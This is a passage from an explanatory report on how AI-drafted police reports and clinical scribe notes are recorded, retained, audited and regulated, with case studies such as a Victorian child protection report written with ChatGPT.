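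## Can anyone tell afterwards what the machine wrote?

A signed report doesn't show whether the officer or the software wrote a particular sentence. To find out, someone has to compare the report with the first draft, which many systems don't keep.

Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes a demonstration in which police in Arvada, Colorado, staged a call about a stolen car and let a reporter see what Draft One wrote before the officer edited it. The "victim" had spelled her surname M-A-R-T-I-N-E-S and mentioned leaving a vape pen in the car. The draft called her Martinez and the object a "bank pen". The officer corrected both. Because the reporter had seen the first draft, he or she knew that the software had made the errors and the officer had caught them. If the officer had missed the pen error and the draft had not been kept, a later reader couldn't have known whether the software or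 the officer had made it.

A first draft also shows whether the signer changed anything. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tested AI systems for faults and, when they could have a program draft their reports, submitted 150 of 160 without editing them. The researchers could count the unedited reports only because they had kept the drafts. The testers weren't police officers, and nobody's liberty depended on what they wrote.

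Running the software again is a poor way to recover a lost draft. The vendor may have replaced the model, and even the same model can word things differently each time. Suppose a model writes that a driver's eyes were "bloodshot" in 60% of its drafts of one incident. A single rerun would omit the word 40% of the time, so its absence would be weak evidence that the officer had added it. Three reruns would all omit it only about 6% of the time, so that result would be stronger evidence. But this works only with the same model, instructions and input.

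### EFF's public records requests

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and records from dozens of police agencies, including police reports, emails, procurement documents, department policies and software settings. EFF found that officers copied the finished text into their reports and that the draft disappeared when they closed the browser window. Axon stored neither the first draft nor any later version, so if an officer generated several drafts about one incident, nobody could check afterwards whether they differed.

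Agencies had an audit log, but it contained none of the draft's text. It recorded officers' requests for drafts, their signed acknowledgements, and changes to the settings. EFF found no way for an agency to export a list of all its Draft One users or reports, so an auditor might have had to check each officer's log separately.

Agencies varied in whether they could find their AI-drafted reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put an AI-use notice in each one. It searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce a list of theirs. When a Politico reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-drafted reports in 2024, Axon first told the department that it had no filter for them, then exported the data from its own internal tracking, which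 the department couldn't see.

EFF concluded that there was "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage". That goes slightly too far, because Palm Beach could have drawn a random sample from its 3,000 reports and checked them against the footage. But without the first drafts, such an audit couldn't have shown how many errors the officers had corrected or added.

### "By design"

In a roundtable that EFF quotes, Axon's product manager for Draft One told customers that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He added that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. Extra copies of reports that name victims and witnesses are a real privacy risk. The disclosure argument is harder to defend, since a draft creates disclosure problems mainly because the defence may be entitled to see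 it.

Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while rewriting it. EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has one author, while an AI-drafted report has two sources. It argued that the text Axon supplies and the officer's edited version could and should count as separate records.

EFF has the better argument about the first draft, because the software may have written things the officer never believed, whereas an officer's own successive wordings are one person's changes of mind. The word-processor comparison works better for later versions. PORAC, a California police group, made a similar point when it opposed an early version of the state's law on AI-drafted reports. Its president told KVPR (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025) that keeping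 every draft and interim version would burden short-staffed forces and expose them to broad liability.

Deleting the draft also lets a dishonest officer blame the software for a lie, as EFF pointed out, and leaves an honest officer who overlooked the software's mistake unable to prove that the software made it.

### What Draft One keeps now

Axon has since changed the product. EFF said in its investigation that Draft One couldn't comply with the California bill, which would require agencies to keep the first draft as long as the final report. The bill became law that October. Police in Fresno told KVPR that Draft One already produced the required audit trail, but that they were still working with Axon on how to store the first draft. Axon scheduled a new setting for December 2025.

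A Draft One setting lets an agency keep each original draft and download it as a text file, according to Axon's May 2026 guide. The setting is off by default and available only in the United States, so not in Canada, where the RCMP has tested Draft One. Agencies can now also produce a report of Draft One use across all their officers, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. The audit log also has more detail than EFF described. It includes the incident type and charge level, so an auditor can see if an officer was blocked from drafting a felony report and then relabelled the incident to get a draft.

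The software keeps only the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report. An auditor can compare that draft with the signed report to see what changed, but not who changed it or when. If a supervisor rewrote a sentence, the change would look like the officer's.

More seriously, Axon doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated before the software produced the draft. The log shows only that the officer provided something. Because the software works the officer's input into its prose, a false statement from the officer can appear in the first draft and look like the software's invention.

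Drafts can also be deleted before the final reports. An agency can set the system to delete a draft once all the footage it was based on is gone, though Axon advises against this option for agencies that must keep their reports longer. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative when part of a case is sealed deletes the whole original draft unless someone has saved a copy first.

Axon can learn from officers' edits even where an agency doesn't keep the drafts. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, complained that Draft One "does not track its rate of errors", according to Westword. But Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a program that compares drafts with the submitted reports at agencies that have volunteered to share data. The program removes personal details and keeps summaries of the edits for up to seven years.

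In Axon's example, the surviving summary records only the "addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon". That would be useless in a particular case, but thousands of summaries could show what officers correct most often. Axon doesn't appear to have published figures on this, and they would leave out any errors that officers didn't notice.

### Scribe recordings last weeks, not years

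According to Physicians Practice (2026), a visit with an AI scribe produces an audio stream, an interim transcript, a draft note and data about the visit, and the vendor holds all of them. Published retention periods vary widely. The figures below come from Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCSF Health, Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* and Commure's *Data retention policy*.

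| Organisation or product | Material | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript | 14 days |
| UCSF Health | Recordings | Up to 30 days |
| Heidi | Transcripts and notes | 1 to 90 days, as the customer chooses |
| Microsoft's Dragon Copilot | Audio and transcript | Up to 90 days |
| Commure Scribe | Audio, transcripts and generated notes | 6 years |

Commure seems to be unusual. Most American health care institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and many never receive the audio, according to a blog summary of the *New England Journal of Medicine* article *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025). The doctor's edited version of the note stays in the health record. Patients can read it, but a doctor told the Oman Observer that patients typically can't get the audio or transcript.

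Privacy rules favour deletion because a consultation can include a patient's sexual history, remarks about relatives and much else that doesn't belong in the note. *Data minimisation*, a principle of data protection law, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Under *Guidance for IG professionals*, NHS England's advice for information governance staff, an organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, except for material it needs to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* includes model wording for patients, which says the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes.

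This approach depends on the clinician checking the note. If a doctor overlooks an invented allergy and signs the note, deleting the recording removes the best evidence that the patient never mentioned one. A clinic could use the monitoring exception to keep a random sample of recordings, tell those patients why, and delete each recording only after someone has compared it with the note.

American institutions have another motive. According to the journal article's summary, their main concern is malpractice liability, because a patient's lawyer could demand the transcript. But the transcript could also prove that the doctor gave a warning the patient denies hearing. Negligence claims often begin a year or more after the visit, long after a recording kept for 90 days has been deleted.

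A clinic that wants to delete the audio could still keep the first draft. This adds little to the privacy risk because the signed note already contains most of the same information. The draft would show whether the scribe or the doctor introduced the allergy, though nobody could replay the consultation to check what the patient said.

### What a sufficient record would hold

A record that lets an outsider trace a disputed sentence needs more than the first draft.

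| Part of the record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Source recording and its hash | Whether this is the unaltered recording that the software used |
| Versions of the speech recogniser and language model | Which software to test for the same fault |
| Prompt or template | Whether the instructions encouraged the error |
| The signer's notes and dictation | Whether the signer supplied the detail |
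| Transcript with speaker labels | Whether the error came before the language model |
| First draft | What the software wrote |
| Each edit, with its author and time | Who changed the text |
| Time link from each sentence | Where to listen |

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one second of the recording would change the hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the software used it.

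The prompt matters because a vendor could use it to make its model play down the vendor's own equipment, a concern Stanley raised. Vendors could protect their trade secrets by filing each version of the prompt with a court or an independent body and putting only its hash in the record.

Time links make checking much quicker, because a lawyer can listen to ten seconds of audio instead of an hour. Jorgensen and colleagues say that comparing a transcript with the audio is very time-consuming, and that officers won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript without the recording. But *From Weapons to Events* warns that a linked claim can look as if someone has already checked it. A sentence based only on what the officer saw or smelled should have no link, and the record should mark it as the officer's own observation.

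A system that Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEye*, built with the police in Rochester, New York, already does much of this bookkeeping. It reviews body-camera footage instead of drafting reports. The software divides each recording into 30-second windows and stores the model's raw output for each one, along with a hash:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*f*, *i*, *o*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes. Here *f* is the hash of the source file, *i* the number of the window, *o*ᵢ the model's output, *t*ᵢ the time the system recorded it, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ the hash of the previous window. Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing, deleting or reordering a window breaks the chain at that point.

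When an officer corrects something, the system keeps the original and adds the new value, the officer's identity and the time to a second chained log. It then rebuilds the current version by applying the corrections in order.

The team has run the system on 993 Rochester recordings, but it isn't yet in daily use. It can work on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so this kind of record-keeping doesn't need a data centre. The hashes can reveal that someone altered an entry, but they can't show that the entry was originally true. Someone who controlled the whole database could also rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash, so a department should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as the prosecutor's office.

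### Three ways to the same false sentence

The hypothetical traffic stop shows why the record needs all these parts. The passenger said he had drunk a couple of beers, but the signed report states that the driver admitted drinking. That sentence could have come about in at least three ways.

| | Software's error | Officer's edit | Officer's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript attributes the beers to | The driver | The passenger | The passenger |
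| Officer's typed note | None | None | "Driver had a couple of beers" |
| First draft | The driver admitted drinking | The passenger admitted drinking | The driver admitted drinking |
| Edit to the sentence | None | Officer changes "passenger" to "driver" at 11:42 pm | None |
| Signed report | The driver admitted drinking | The driver admitted drinking | The driver admitted drinking |

With only the signed report and the footage, a defence lawyer could show that the sentence is false but not who introduced it. The first draft would reveal the officer's edit, but it would be the same in the other two cases. The transcript would distinguish those two cases, because the wrong man's name would appear in it only in the case of the software's error. But even if the transcript has the passenger's name right, the language model could have confused the two men on its own. Only the officer's note would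 show which of them made the mistake, and Draft One doesn't keep it.

The full record also links to the moment in the recording when the passenger speaks, so the lawyer can quickly hear whose words they were. It can't show whether an officer who changed "passenger" to "driver" was lying or remembered the stop wrongly. A court would have to decide that, but the lawyer would know to ask about 11:42 pm.

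### Why a text detector can't do the same job

Some programs look for statistical patterns in wording to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They couldn't solve the traffic-stop case, because the signed report is identical in all three versions and would get the same score each time. The score also wouldn't show whether the sentence was true, because software that polishes an officer's dictated account produces machine-like wording for facts that came from the officer.

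AI-written text is also hard to detect in police reports because the reports are formulaic even without AI, officers edit the drafts, and a disputed sentence may be only ten words long. In a test by Adams and colleagues, supervisors couldn't identify the AI-assisted reports any better than chance.

Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many reports that officers wrote themselves. Suppose software drafted 300 of a department's 1,000 reports, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 270 AI-drafted reports and 70 that officers wrote alone, so about one flag in five would be wrong. It would also miss 30 AI-drafted reports. If the department kept a log of who requested each draft, it could check the log instead of guessing.

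### What keeping it would cost

Storing the text costs little. A 400-word draft takes up about 2.4 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would need roughly 240 megabytes, less than an hour of typical body-camera video would. Departments have to keep much of that video anyway. Clinical audio isn't very large either. At a common compression rate for speech, 4,400 consultations of 15 minutes, about a year's work for a busy doctor, would take up around 16 gigabytes. Building the time links and edit histories would probably cost a vendor more than storing them.

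The privacy risk is harder to reduce. If the software wrongly names a bystander as a suspect and the officer removes the name, the stored draft still contains the false accusation. Agencies would need to restrict access to drafts, log who opens them and delete them when they delete the report.

Keeping the record would also create more work in litigation. Prosecutors would have another document to review and possibly disclose, and defence lawyers could question officers about hundreds of harmless changes. But the record could quickly settle some disputes, such as whether an officer added an admission after the software had finished the draft.

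Clinics have similar worries. Jim Flynn, a health care lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, warned that keeping too much AI material creates its own risk in litigation and that leftover material can make the clinical note less clear. Alaap Shah recommended storing reviewed content in the health record, drafts under a separate retention policy, and system logs in technical files. A clinic could then keep its first drafts for years without making the next doctor read through them.

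## What do laws, prosecutors and health bodies require?

Rules on AI-drafted records can require a notice that AI was used, a signed statement that the author checked the text, retention of the first draft, an audit log, or limits on what the vendor does with the data. California requires all five from its police, but most other places require only one or two. A few authorities refuse AI-drafted records altogether. Most rules that apply to AI scribes are older than the software and hold clinicians responsible for what they sign.

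### California's law, clause by clause

California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most detailed law on AI-drafted police reports. It began as Senate Bill 524, which the state's public defenders' association sponsored, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

The section covers tools that draft a narrative from body-camera or dashboard-camera recordings and tools that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It does not seem to cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes in the result, although a chatbot can invent details just as easily.

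Clause (a), which covers the notice and the signature, requires every agency to have a policy that AI-drafted reports must name each AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The bill originally required this notice on every page, but the final law also allows it in the body of the text. The notice is the same whether the software tidied one paragraph or wrote the entire report.

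The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". This is a stronger promise than Axon's default wording, in which the officer vouches only for their recollection, but the officer can still sign without playing the recording.

Under clause (b), the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines this draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which leaves two gaps. If an officer generates a second draft and works from that one, the agency only has to keep the first. And if the software included details the officer typed in, a lawyer could argue that AI didn't produce the draft alone. The law doesn't require agencies to keep what the officer typed.

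Clause (b) also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This is fair to officers, who haven't yet adopted the text, and it stops a defence lawyer from presenting the draft as something the officer said. The lawyer could still use the draft to show where an error came from. The clause may make it harder to demand the draft under California's ordinary disclosure rules, which cover witnesses' statements, but it can't narrow prosecutors' constitutional duty to disclose evidence under *Brady v. Maryland*.

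Clause (c) requires an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the report came from. The agency must keep this trail for as long as it keeps the report. The clause doesn't cover the software version, the transcript or the edits, and it doesn't require the agency to keep the footage itself.

Clause (d) bars vendors from sharing, selling or using the agency's information except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order, but lets them access it for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement". The last phrase is vague enough to cover much product development, probably including Axon's program for learning from officers' edits.

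Agencies had less than three months between the governor's signature and the law's start date. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department summarised the law for its staff in a newsletter dated 15 December, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The department told staff to put the statement on each page, which is stricter than the final law, and said it would later issue a manual addition or a field directive.

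### Utah and the other states

Utah acted first, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It took effect on 7 May 2025, before Heber City tested its drafting tools that autumn. A report written wholly or partly by AI must contain a disclaimer, which the agency can word as it chooses, and the author must certify that they have "read and reviewed" the report for accuracy. Agencies must also have a policy that lists which AI tools staff may use and for what.

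Utah's law is broader than California's in that it covers any police report or other law enforcement record made with generative AI, including one with text pasted from a chatbot. But it doesn't require agencies to keep the first draft or an audit log, and it puts no limits on vendors.

The Utah Legislature's 2026 bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, would have required each agency to publish on a website the safeguard settings its software offers and say whether it requires them, leaves them off or lets staff bypass them. Utah's first law does not make this information public, and EFF and Mother Jones had to learn it from public records. The bill's examples closely match Draft One's optional checks: minimum editing, AI-use notices, planted errors and limits on types of crime.

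The bill did not become law. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to none in February, but the House returned it and the Senate filed it on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

Only Utah and California required such notices in October 2025, according to Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026) compares those two early-adopting states with two others, Texas and Colorado, but describes no third law on report drafting. Texas's law covers transparency and prohibited uses of AI, and Colorado's covers discrimination by high-risk systems. States outside the comparison may have newer laws on report drafting.

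Police in many other states use the tools without a state rule, as they did in Wyoming in August 2026. That September, News From The States reported that some police in New Jersey were waiting for regulations while others had started using the tools without them.

### What happens if an officer breaks the rules

California's section 13663 sets no penalty. Agency policy requires the notice and signature, so an officer who leaves them out breaks that policy, and the agency decides whether to act. Knowingly putting a false statement in a police report is already a crime in California, but an officer who overlooked an admission the AI invented hasn't knowingly lied.

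The accused gains little from a breach either. California's constitution generally keeps relevant evidence in a criminal case even if the police broke a state law, so a missing notice is unlikely to get a report excluded. If an agency deletes the first draft, the defence can argue that it destroyed evidence. But under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that was only potentially useful doesn't violate the federal Constitution unless the police acted in bad faith, so a clerk's mistake with a retention setting wouldn't be enough.

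In Utah, an agency's policy must warn staff that breaking it "may result in administrative disciplinary action", so the chief can punish an officer but doesn't have to. The failed 2026 bill stated explicitly that an agency's failure to comply wouldn't prevent the use of the resulting evidence.

Officers can also easily evade these duties. Ferguson describes officers who pasted AI narratives into reports they presented as their own, which bypassed the notices and audit trails. Their chiefs couldn't tell which reports AI had drafted. An agency can catch this only by comparing its reports with the vendor's usage log, and that won't work if the officer used a chatbot on a personal phone.

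The laws still have some use, because many officers follow written rules without the threat of a fine, and a defence lawyer can ask in front of a jury why a report lacks the notice that state law requires. But the lawyer can do this only in the few cases that reach trial, and only if they already suspect that AI was involved.

### King County refuses AI-assisted reports

Prosecutors can have a more immediate effect than these statutes because they decide which reports to accept. In a memo of 25 September 2024, which GeekWire published in full, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, told police that it wouldn't accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. Fair and Just Prosecution describes the office as the first in the country to publicly announce such a refusal.

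Daniel Clark, the chief deputy who wrote the memo, acknowledged that reports take a long time and that some departments are very short of staff. He said most AI products didn't meet federal security rules for criminal justice information. Draft One did, but he objected that the software alone determined which parts of the audio were unintelligible, that it kept no record of its draft or the officer's changes, and that it made errors small enough for an officer to miss.

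He worried most about what would then happen to the officer. Officers in the county declare under penalty of perjury that their reports are accurate. If a report turns out to be false, prosecutors may have to tell the defence in later cases that the officer's honesty is in question, which can end a police career. Without the first draft, the officer couldn't prove that the mistake was an oversight rather than a lie.

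Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and that an officer had to review and approve each report. That doesn't answer Clark's point, because he was describing errors that remain after an officer's review.

Clark wrote that the office would refuse AI-drafted reports "for now" and hoped that they would become reliable. A later EFF post mentions the refusal again without mentioning a change, but this is weak evidence that the refusal still stood at the end of 2026. One reason for the refusal has certainly weakened, since American agencies can now set Draft One to keep the first draft. A prosecutor could reasonably accept reports from departments that use this setting and refuse the others.

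The refusal is also hard to enforce. The supervisors in Adams and colleagues' study couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports, and there is no reason to think prosecutors would do better. If an officer conceals the use of AI, the office doesn't get the warning that a notice would have given it.

### Warnings in Wayne County and Maricopa County

Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has advised police to be cautious with AI, according to Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, but she has not refused reports drafted with it. The Daily Press reported in October 2026 that she had warned the county's police chiefs in a letter that AI errors could jeopardise cases in court, and that she was working on a policy for police and public safety departments but had not yet issued it.

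*Integrating AI* (2025), a guide from the Prosecutors' Center for Excellence, advises prosecutors' offices to find out which AI tools their police agencies are adopting and to write a policy for their own use of AI. An office that doesn't know which tools its police use can't know how many of its cases already depend on AI-drafted reports.

The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, suggested wording for police to use when disclosing AI use. Tom Van Dorn, who handles the office's relations with police, emailed it to them on 10 November 2026, according to *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026). *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) made the email public. A county court had recently refused to find probable cause for an arrest after reading an AI-use notice. Van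 Dorn admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges wanted in such notices.

His template states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. It also states that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation, and that AI played no part in establishing them or determining probable cause.

That may be accurate for an officer who wrote a report and had software polish it, but it describes Draft One poorly, because Draft One produces the narrative before the officer has written anything. If an officer adds the template to a Draft One report in which the software invented an admission, the template will be false too, and it will discourage readers from looking for the invented admission. California's notice is vaguer but true.

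The template also can't solve the incentive problem the court's decision created. An officer who discloses AI use risks losing the probable cause finding, and can avoid that risk by saying nothing. A judge who wants honest notices would have to treat a report with a detailed notice more favorably than one with no notice.

The Arizona Department of Public Safety, whose trooper wrote the report in that case, has a stricter checking rule than California or Utah. Its representative told ABC News (*DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026) that troopers must compare each draft with the body-camera footage and other evidence, and verify times, names, locations and actions. A supervisor then reviews the report. Troopers must also complete training before using the tool. Following this rule should catch many invented details, but the representative didn't say how the department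 checks that troopers follow it, or what happens to those who don't.

### Clinical notes in Ontario and England

Health authorities focus mostly on making sure that patients know about the recording and that clinicians check the note. They focus much less on whether later readers know that AI drafted it.

In Ontario, doctors are responsible for the accuracy of their records however they produce them. The province's health privacy law also requires clinics to take reasonable steps to keep information accurate enough for its purpose, and patients can ask for corrections. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which helps doctors with legal problems, advises them to get the patient's consent before using an AI scribe and to note that consent in the record.

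Ontario doesn't require a separate attestation for each note, though Supply Ontario has agreed to ask vendors about building one into their software. Penalties depend on someone noticing an error. The province's medical college can then discipline a doctor who keeps careless records, and the privacy commissioner can fine those who break the privacy law.

Under NHS England's guidance, clinicians should check an AI scribe's output before it enters the record and tell patients about the recording. Using the scribe counts as part of the patient's care, so a clinic doesn't need written consent, though patients can object. The clinician attests to the note by approving it.

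England puts more of the burden on organisations than Ontario does. National safety standards require both the manufacturer and the organisation using a scribe to assess its clinical risks, and under the guidance a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device. Before a clinic buys a product, these steps could reveal that it tends to invent allergies. They don't help anyone check a particular note, especially since the guidance allows the clinic to delete the recording after sign-off.

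The General Medical Council requires doctors to keep accurate records and could penalise one who signs false notes without checking them. As in Ontario, the penalty applies to poor record-keeping of any kind, whether or not AI was involved.

### The United States has a patchwork

No general federal rule requires American doctors to tell patients that AI drafts their notes. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a clinic share a recording with an AI scribe's vendor without the patient's consent if a contract limits how the vendor uses it. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent before anyone records a private conversation, so clinics there have to ask patients first.

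Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires the treating clinician to sign the note and can refuse to pay if the signature is missing. Its guidance doesn't require the note to identify who or what transcribed it. A clinician who bills for an examination that the scribe invented could be liable under the False Claims Act. The Act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate fraud, and signing hundreds of notes without reading them might count as reckless disregard.

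Some state laws go further:

- **Texas** requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates and to tell their patients. Breaches can bring civil penalties. This clearly covers a scribe that suggests diagnoses, but one that only summarises the visit may fall outside it. A newer Texas law has a wider duty to tell patients about AI used in their care.
- **Illinois** requires therapists to get a client's written consent before AI helps with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.
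- **California** requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The rule doesn't cover notes in the patient's record.

California requires a notice on an AI-drafted police report even after an officer has reviewed it, but doesn't require one on an AI-drafted message to a patient if a clinician has reviewed it. The exemption for reviewed messages is easier to defend when the patient can reply that the message is wrong. It would be a bad model for clinical notes, which an insurer or a court might read years later.

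### Australia and the European Union

Ahpra, the agency that regulates Australian health professionals, tells practitioners to check the accuracy of each record an AI scribe produces. It also tells them to get consent before recording a consultation and warns that recording without it can be a crime in some parts of the country. Practitioners who ignore their obligations can face disciplinary action.

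Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, classifies scribes by what their makers intend them to do. A product that only transcribes or summarises isn't a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment the practitioner didn't mention is. A scribe intended only to summarise may still invent a treatment step, as some did in Ontario's tests, and so can influence treatment without being regulated as a medical device.

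In the European Union, older data protection law currently covers more of the problem than the AI Act. Systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence are high-risk under the Act, but it doesn't mention report drafting, so lawyers could argue about whether a tool like Draft One counts as high-risk.

A 2016 EU directive on police data requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, facts from personal assessments. A draft that turns an officer's shout of "drop the gun" into a statement that the suspect was armed arguably violates this. The directive also requires police systems to log when someone alters, consults or discloses personal data. The log shows that a change took place but needn't include the earlier wording. The UK kept both duties in its own law after leaving the EU.

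The General Data Protection Regulation requires European clinics to tell patients how their data is used, to keep it accurate and to correct errors. Regulators can impose heavy fines, but are unlikely to do so over a single wrong line in a note.

### Which rules would reveal a plausible false sentence?

| Rule | Who must learn that AI was used | Who checks the text | What must be kept for tracing errors | Consequence of a breach |
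|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 13663 | Readers of the report | Officer verifies the facts | First draft, user's name, list of footage | None stated |
| Utah's 2025 law | Readers of the report | Officer certifies a review | Nothing | Possible discipline |
| King County's 2024 refusal | Not applicable | Officer writes the report alone | Nothing | Prosecutor rejects the report |
| Maricopa County's template | Readers, if the officer uses it | Officer takes responsibility | Nothing | None |
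| Arizona state police policy | Not stated | Trooper compares with footage, supervisor reviews | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ontario's rules for doctors | Patient, by professional advice | Doctor | Nothing specific to AI | Discipline, privacy penalties |
| NHS England's guidance | Patient | Clinician | Recording may go after sign-off | Discipline |
| Medicare's signature rule | Nobody | Clinician signs | Nothing specific to AI | Refused payment |
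| Ahpra's guidance | Patient, with consent | Practitioner | Nothing specific to AI | Discipline |
| EU police data directive | Not specific to AI | Police take reasonable steps | Log of changes | Depends on the country |

In the hypothetical traffic stop, the report falsely stated that the driver had admitted drinking. The driver's lawyer would learn from California's notice that software may have written that sentence. This is useful, but if every report in the department has the same notice, the lawyer has no reason to suspect one report more than another. The officer's signature wouldn't help expose the error, because the officer believes the sentence.

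The first draft wouldn't expose the falsehood either, because if the officer missed the software's error, the draft would contain the same sentence as the final report. The audit trail is more helpful at the start, because the lawyer can use it to find which recording to play.

Of the rules in the table, only the Arizona state police policy requires anyone to compare the draft with the recording before the report becomes official. A trooper who did so carefully could hear the passenger mention the beers, but the check wouldn't always work because the trooper would already have read the draft.

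A legislature could also require random checks by someone who didn't write the report. In the illustrative department from earlier, 77 of 1,000 signed reports still contained an unsupported statement. If an independent reviewer compared 50 of those 1,000 reports, chosen at random, with their footage and recognised every unsupported statement, the chance of finding at least one bad report would be 1 − (1 − 0.077)^50, or about 98%. At an hour per report, the review would take little more than a working week. But any particular report would have only a 5% chance of being checked, so the driver's best protection would still be a lawyer who knows that AI drafted the report and plays the recording before advising him to plead guilty.

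## What happened when invented details reached courts, agencies and patients?

The best-documented cases of AI distorting an official record involve general-purpose chatbots, not the drafting tools that police and clinics buy. Public employees in Australia, England and the United States used ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for official documents, and a regulator, a parliamentary committee and a judge later described this use. Investigators in Australia and England identified a particular false or distorted detail, while the American judge knew that an agent had used ChatGPT but didn't identify anything it had invented.

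### The doll in the court report

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court had already removed a young child from the parents' care under interim orders and needed the report to decide on longer-term protection. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against this child.

According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the worker's report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. But it later listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided, and treated this as a notable strength in how they supported the child's development.

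The doll existed, so it wasn't a fabricated detail in the usual sense, but the report presented a warning sign as a reason for reassurance. Someone checking each sentence against the case file might have passed it if they asked only whether the family had such a toy. The same part of the report called sexually violent behaviour "alleged misconduct" and praised the parents' care.

Nobody could establish exactly what the worker had typed, because ChatGPT keeps a user's history in the user's own account and the department's logs recorded only that someone had visited the website. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make documents look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, but denied entering personal information and claimed to have checked and corrected the output.

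The investigators didn't accept the denial. People's names appeared often in the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and the investigators doubted that a worker who wanted to save time would have removed the names and then put them back. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had entered clients' names when showing them how to use the tool. The investigators found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had given ChatGPT names and other details of the case. The worker had resigned by then, which limited how far the department could pursue its questions.

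The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report. Many of the errors described earlier are hard to catch without the recording, but the manager could have caught this one by comparing the passage on toys with what the report had already stated about the doll.

A lawyer for the department raised concerns about a week later, on the day of a further hearing, after noticing the report's odd language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. Neither the court nor the child protection service changed its decisions about the child because of the faulty report.

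The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The true number could be higher or lower, because the reviewers relied on clues such as American spelling, ornate sentences and an unusually positive tone. They sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor work, which was also a concern in this unit.

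One of their examples describes a dirty family home in novelistic detail, including empty pizza boxes and a "musty odor". A worker may have seen and smelled all of it, or a language model could have produced it from a note that the house was untidy. The wording alone doesn't show which. The reviewers judged that none of the other cases had distorted the risk to a child as badly as the report about the doll. The investigators read documents from nine of those cases and agreed about those nine.

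Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened ChatGPT on department devices in the second half of 2023. The department had little success finding out whether they used it for case work. When its chief information officer emailed all of them to ask for examples of safe use, ten replied.

The department cited its existing technology rules, its privacy training and sessions on AI risks it had held for managers. The investigators found that none of this had taught ordinary staff how such tools work or when to avoid them. They concluded that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, one on accuracy and one on security. They required it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

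The department accepted the breaches but argued that the investigation hadn't found any staff using AI to generate content for sensitive work. The Commissioner's office replied that it had found staff doing this.

### A football match that never took place

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. On 16 October the city council's safety advisory group followed the preference of West Midlands Police and advised Villa not to give the visiting fans any tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to meet again on 24 October and asked the police to set out their evidence in writing.

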